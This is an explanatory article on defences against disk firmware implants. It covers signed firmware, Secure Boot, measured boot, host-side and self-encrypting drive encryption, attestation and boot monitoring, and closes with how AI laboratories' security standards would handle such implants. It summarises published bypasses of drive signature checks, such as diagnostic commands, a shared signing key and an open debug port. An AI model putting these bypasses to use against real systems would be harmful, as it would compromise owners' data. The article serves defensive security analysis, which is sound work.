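A disk implant works only if altered firmware gets into the drive and the computer then accepts what the drive returns. Some defences interfere with one of these steps, and others limit the damage afterwards. Because there is no public sample of the Equation Group's implant, the evidence comes from researchers who attacked these defences on other drives or tested them against other malware.

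### Signed firmware

Signed firmware is meant to keep an implant out of the drive. The Equation Group's installers worked remotely, as trulycrisp points out, so they needed drives that would accept altered firmware from the computer. A drive that checks signatures should refuse altered firmware.

Whether a drive detects rewritten firmware depends heavily on when it checks. The disk module wrote to the system area through the manufacturers' private commands, so a drive that checked only ordinary updates might never have examined the change. A drive that verifies its firmware at every start might still detect the change, if an intruder cannot rewrite the checking code.

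Meijer and van Gastel, in *Self-encrypting deception* (2019), examined nine solid-state drive models from three manufacturers. All nine had protections against unauthorised code, such as signature checks on updates, but the researchers found ways around them on most of the models.

The weakness found in the Crucial MX100, a drive released in 2014, is the closest match to the Equation Group's attack. The drive's maker signed the firmware with a strong method but left in a diagnostic command that could change any part of the drive's working memory. The researchers concluded that malware on the computer could use this command to infect the firmware, hide there and survive a reinstallation of the operating system, but they do not report building such malware.

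Crucial blocked this method in the MX300, released in 2016, by requiring a signature to unlock the diagnostic commands. The researchers found several memory faults in the new firmware but could not use them to take control. They succeeded only by connecting equipment to a chip on the circuit board and changing early start-up code, which the drive did not verify. This attack required physical access to the drive, so the MX300 is fairly good evidence that signatures can make a remote attack much harder.

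The Sandisk X600, released in 2017, did verify that early code. The researchers got past the check through a flaw in the controller's read-only memory, which affects every drive with the same controller. Worse, they found that Sandisk used the same secret key to make and check signatures, so every drive had to contain it. Anyone who extracted the key from one X600 could sign firmware that all the others would accept. An attacker might therefore need physical access only to a single drive bought for the purpose.

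An attacker with physical access could also bypass the signature check on altered updates for three Kioxia data-centre drives, the CM6, PM6 and PM7. *Kioxia* (rcorrea35, 2024), a Google security advisory, reports that the drives had an open debug port, a connection engineers use to control a chip during testing. The attacker could reach the port without opening the drive's case and use it to run code on the drive's two main processor cores.

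The altered firmware might not have lasted, because these drives also protect their stored firmware with a code that an attacker could not calculate without a shared secret. NIST's *CVE-2024-7726*, the entry in the US vulnerability database, describes the bypass but does not mention this limit, so someone who read only the entry could overestimate the danger. The advisory lists no fixed version of the firmware.

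A buyer would not have learned from the drives' security certificates that the port exposed the two cores running the main firmware. A third core, which handles security functions, had US government certification for cryptographic equipment.

*Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure*, a draft NIST guide (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), recommends that manufacturers disable debug ports before a drive leaves the factory. If a port stays enabled, opening it should require a cryptographic challenge, and it should close again at every restart. This would have blocked the Kioxia attack, but only the manufacturer can build it in.

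Signatures offer no protection if an attacker can get malicious firmware signed. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that intruders could gain access to a manufacturer's source code or signing equipment and publish altered files with valid signatures. Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues cite the ShadowHammer campaign, in which attackers spread malicious updates through a compromised update system despite signature checks.

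### Secure Boot and measured boot

Secure Boot makes it harder for a drive to load malicious start-up code onto the computer. The motherboard's firmware reads the start-up program from the disk, checks its signature against a list of trusted certificates, and runs it only if the check succeeds. IRATEMONK dates from a time when computers generally ran whatever boot record the disk returned. With Secure Boot on, a substituted boot record should produce an error message instead of an infection. The firmware checks the copy already in memory, so the drive cannot supply a genuine program for the check and a different one afterwards.

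Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues report that Secure Boot is often off or badly configured, because of older software or for convenience. It also accepts genuine programs with known flaws until somebody revokes them, which is how the BlackLotus bootkit got past it. A malicious drive could in principle do the same by returning an old, signed start-up program in place of the current one.

Measured boot keeps a record of what ran, without blocking anything. The record is in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most modern computers. Before running each start-up program, the computer calculates the program's hash and sends it to the TPM, which combines it with the value it already holds:

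new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next program)

H is a one-way hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so malicious code can add to the record but cannot remove its own entry. The TPM can sign the final value together with a fresh random number from a server, which then compares the value with the expected one. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old, clean report.

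Measured boot is useful against an implant that acts only at some startups, as IRATEMONK could, because it records every startup, including any at which the drive returns a different program. Someone still has to collect the records and investigate the differences.

Secure Boot and measured boot check code the computer has received from the drive. A drive with altered firmware passes if it returns genuine start-up code, and it can still tamper with other files later. Zaddach and colleagues' altered drive changed data as the computer wrote it, and neither defence would necessarily detect that.

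NVMe drives add a further risk because they can access the computer's memory directly. Eclypsium's *Applying Zero Trust in the Supply Chain to Prevent DMA Attacks* warns that compromised firmware in such a drive could let an attacker run code before the operating system loads. The drive might change a program in memory after the computer has verified it. Eclypsium sells firmware security products, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but *Pandora's Box in Your SSD* also describes attacks of this general kind.

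### Encryption by the computer and by the drive

With host-side encryption, the computer encrypts each block before sending it to the drive and decrypts it after reading it back. The drive never holds the key or the readable data. A disk implant can still copy blocks, but it cannot read a password from them or recognise a particular file to change.

Host-side encryption also limits tampering, though it doesn't usually detect it. Many programs, including VeraCrypt and later versions of Windows' BitLocker, use a method called XTS, which encrypts data in 16-byte pieces. According to Meijer and van Gastel, XTS does not check whether anyone has altered the data. If the drive changes one encrypted piece, the computer decrypts it into 16 effectively random bytes. The chance that these bytes match a particular value the attacker wants is:

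1 ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁹

An implant could damage an encrypted file but could not realistically insert chosen code. It could also return an older encrypted version of a block, which would decrypt correctly and could in principle undo part of a security update.

The computer cannot encrypt the whole disk, because the program that asks for the disk password has to be readable before anyone enters the password. If a rewritten drive replaced this program, the attacker could capture the password. Host-side encryption therefore works best with Secure Boot, which checks the unencrypted part of the disk.

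Encryption software usually keeps its key in the computer's memory, where an NVMe drive with unrestricted memory access could read it. Computers can limit which areas of memory a device may access, and Meijer and van Gastel mention software that keeps keys in the processor instead. These measures reduce the risk but do not remove it, since such attacks have bypassed memory restrictions.

A self-encrypting drive receives readable data from the computer and encrypts it with a key that the drive's firmware manages. This could protect the data on a stolen laptop, but even a perfectly built drive cannot protect data from its own firmware, which handles the data before encryption and controls the key.

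Many of these drives did not protect a stolen laptop either. Meijer and van Gastel tested whether someone who had the computer, switched off, could read its data without the password:

| Result | Drives |
|---|---|
| Compromised | Crucial MX100, MX200 and MX300; Samsung T3 and T5 |
| Probably compromised | Sandisk X600 |
| Depends on the settings | Samsung 840 EVO and 850 EVO |
| Probably safe | Samsung 950 PRO |

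The most common fault was that the encryption key did not depend on the password. The drive compared the password with a stored value, then unlocked itself with a key it already had. On the MX100, the researchers changed this comparison in the drive's memory so that the drive accepted any password. The MX300 did use the password, but the standard BitLocker set-up left extra copies of a central key that did not require the user's password to open.

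BitLocker made the problem worse because, if a drive advertised its own encryption, BitLocker relied on it by default instead of using software encryption. Many people therefore depended on the drive's encryption without knowing it. The three manufacturers sold roughly 60% of solid-state drives between 2014 and 2018, although the researchers tested only a few of their models. They published the findings in November 2018, and Microsoft changed the default in a preview version of Windows soon afterwards.

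These drives are old, and newer ones may have better encryption. But the argument for self-encrypting drives used to be speed, and Meijer and van Gastel point out that ordinary processors now have built-in instructions for encryption. They recommend adding encryption software, preferably with published and audited code. Chandramouli and Hibbard likewise advise against relying mainly on the storage system's encryption to protect sensitive data.

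A control list from RAND, a US research institute, recommends "hardware-based encryption" for stored model weights. An AI laboratory could read this as advice to buy self-encrypting drives, which would not protect it against a disk implant. Encryption hardware outside the drive would be much more useful.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes a stronger defence than ordinary host-side encryption, in which model weights would arrive encrypted at an AI accelerator, which would decrypt them internally and encrypt them again before the computer could access them. Neither a malicious drive nor malware on the computer would have access to unencrypted weights. Current accelerators do not fully support this. According to the standard, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the computer's main processor for memory isolation, and commercial products are generally not designed to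 resist physical attacks.

### Attestation and roots of trust

The defences above let an owner limit what a drive does, but they do not show which firmware it is running. Attestation could provide this information. A drive's ordinary firmware cannot report reliably on itself, because altered firmware could return the same answer as the genuine version. The report has to start from a root of trust, a component that is usually fixed in hardware and that all later checks assume is correct.

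NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193), published in final form in 2018, cover protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting changes, and recovering from them securely. *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience*, a page from the firmware vendor AMI, says the guidelines apply to storage devices and call for detecting altered firmware before it runs.

Recovery would be particularly useful in a drive, because an owner might not have to throw the drive away after an intrusion if it could restore its firmware from a protected copy. However, SP 800-193 is guidance for manufacturers, and its publication doesn't show that a particular drive follows it.

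Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a standard called the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for attestation in storage. In outline, a check would work like this:

1. The drive's root of trust calculates a hash of the firmware.
2. The drive sends the computer a certificate that identifies its hardware, along with the hash and details of its configuration.
3. The computer compares these with known good values.
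4. If they do not match, the computer can isolate the drive before using it.

NIST recommends SPDM version 1.4 or later in draft guidance with a comment period ending in September 2026. Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design that chip makers can build into their products, could provide the hardware for such checks in a drive's controller. It is unclear how many data-centre drives include Caliptra or support SPDM.

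At least one manufacturer has already offered firmware attestation for hard drives. The equipment list for a NIST project on checking the integrity of computers includes three 18-terabyte Seagate drives with an interface for it. The project's final guide describes checking devices on delivery and periodically during use. The equipment list shows that the feature existed, but not whether an attacker could deceive it.

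An attacker might avoid detection by changing the firmware after it has been measured at start-up. The Kioxia debug port and the MX100's diagnostic command both gave access to working memory, where someone could alter firmware that had already passed the check. The change would disappear when the power went off unless the attacker also altered the stored copy. Attestation would still make a lasting implant harder, because the root of trust measures the stored copy at the next start.

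Records that differ from drive to drive are harder to check. Sutherland and colleagues hid a file by editing a drive's defect list, and a hash of the program code would not have revealed the edit. Including the list in the measurement would not help much, because there is no known good value to compare it with. Attestation might also miss stolen data in the system area if it measured only the firmware.

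### Monitoring what happens at start-up

Peacock, a monitoring tool that Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues proposed in 2026, looks for malware by its behaviour. A small program added to the motherboard's firmware logs the requests that other start-up programs make. Each record also goes into the TPM by the same method as measured boot. When the operating system starts, another program sends the log to a server, which verifies it and searches it for suspicious activity.

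Peacock detected all four known bootkits that the researchers tested it on: Glupteba, BlackLotus, LoJax and MosaicRegressor. They ran these tests mainly in virtual machines and tried only the recording part on a physical computer.

Some of the detection rules looked for known features, such as the name of a setting that MosaicRegressor uses, so the result is good evidence that Peacock can recognise known bootkits but weaker evidence that it would catch a new one. One rule also flagged legitimate start-up programs, so an analyst would have to review the alerts. Peacock must also start before the malware, and malware in the same firmware might interfere with it.

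Peacock does not examine a drive's firmware. It might catch a disk implant indirectly if the drive supplied a start-up program that made unusual requests. It would record nothing useful if the drive altered a file only once the operating system was running.

It also stores its log on the disk, so a malicious drive could return a false copy. The server would reject that copy because it would not match the value in the TPM. A drive could prevent the server from receiving a valid log, but that failure would be a warning.

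The researchers suggest comparing logs from many computers, because a few infected machines should stand out. A laboratory with thousands of identical drives could compare attestation results in the same way. This comparison would work even without a list of approved firmware from the manufacturer, as long as the attacker had not altered most of the drives.

### Replacing the drive

Replacing a drive removes a disk implant without anyone having to find it, but it fails if the intruder has also infected another component. Malware in the motherboard's firmware could reinstall spyware on the new drive, or perhaps alter that drive's firmware if the drive accepted unsigned code. Replacing only the drive makes sense when the team has good reason to trust the motherboard, for example after reading its flash chip directly. Otherwise, replacing the whole computer is safer.

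Restoring a backup can also reinfect new hardware, a risk that Barracuda's customers faced. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend backing up data separately from applications, which lets a team restore its files without restoring infected programs.

The new drive could also arrive with altered firmware. A laboratory that thinks an attacker is watching its orders could take a replacement from existing stock or buy one from a different supplier.

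A team that replaces a drive would do better to keep the old one disconnected until a specialist has examined it, because destroying it immediately would eliminate the evidence. Destruction makes sense when nobody will examine the drive, or when the drive would otherwise go outside the organisation with passwords or other secrets in its hidden storage.

Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that a collection of unwiped drives can become a valuable target, even if each one holds little sensitive information. A laboratory that keeps suspect drives should therefore lock them up and decide in advance how long to store them.

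### What AI laboratories plan and what they have done

Much of the discussion about securing AI laboratories uses five security levels from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 5 should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the company of one co-author.

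A disk implant like the Equation Group's belongs near the top of this scale. The *SL5 Standard*, a 2026 attempt to write detailed requirements for Level 5, assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Kaspersky estimated that the disk module cost millions of dollars, which would be a small part of that budget.

The standard requires AI accelerators to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even if an attacker fully controls the computer. They must also verify their own start-up and support attestation. For other components, the standard mostly refers to existing government frameworks. One of these requires start-up checks on components that support them, so an older drive that doesn't could escape the requirement. The standard is presented as a first draft that concentrates on measures with long lead times, so later versions may cover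 drives more fully.

The standard follows another NIST guide, SP 800-161, for hardware supply. Laboratories would check where components came from, look for counterfeits, and inspect critical hardware with methods such as X-rays. These checks could reveal an extra chip but not altered firmware in a genuine one. The standard also requires laboratories to test a sample of new accelerators to confirm they reject unsigned code. Extending this test to drives would be worthwhile, but the MX100 might have passed it, because its flaw was in a diagnostic command rather than the signature check.

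The standard requires a Level 5 laboratory to keep model weights in isolated areas called Weight Enclaves and to physically limit how fast data can leave them. Larger transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted physical media. Encryption would protect the weights in transit, but the receiving computer would still connect to a device whose firmware it may not be able to verify. Laboratories would therefore need to check the firmware of these drives as carefully as their contents.

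The speed limit should work well against theft of the weights themselves. The standard does not set a figure, but suppose that it were 1 megabit a second. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so copying it out would take:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds ≈ 93 days

The same limit would do little to protect smaller secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the security levels to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. It identifies 44 ways to steal this information and notes that a short conversation can give some of it away. The Equation Group's probable covert store could hold up to 33.5 megabytes, or about 11,000 pages of plain text at 3,000 characters a page. At 1 megabit a second, an attacker could send out that much data in about four and a half minutes.

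None of these documents commits a laboratory to anything. RAND calls its new framework descriptive rather than prescriptive. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the *SL5 Standard*, but it states that being listed as a contributor does not imply endorsement. The task force that wrote it wants laboratories to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. IFP, a US think tank, has published a proposal for a national programme to reach the same level, with hardware security as one of its five parts.

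The laboratories do not publicly state which level they have reached. Lisa Thiergart, who co-wrote the standard, gave a personal estimate in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Thiergart thought most leading laboratories were finishing Level 2 and moving into Level 3, and that the most advanced might be starting on parts of Level 4. Level 3 is meant to defend against threats such as organised criminals and insiders, so a laboratory at that level would not be ready for a state that could rewrite its drives.
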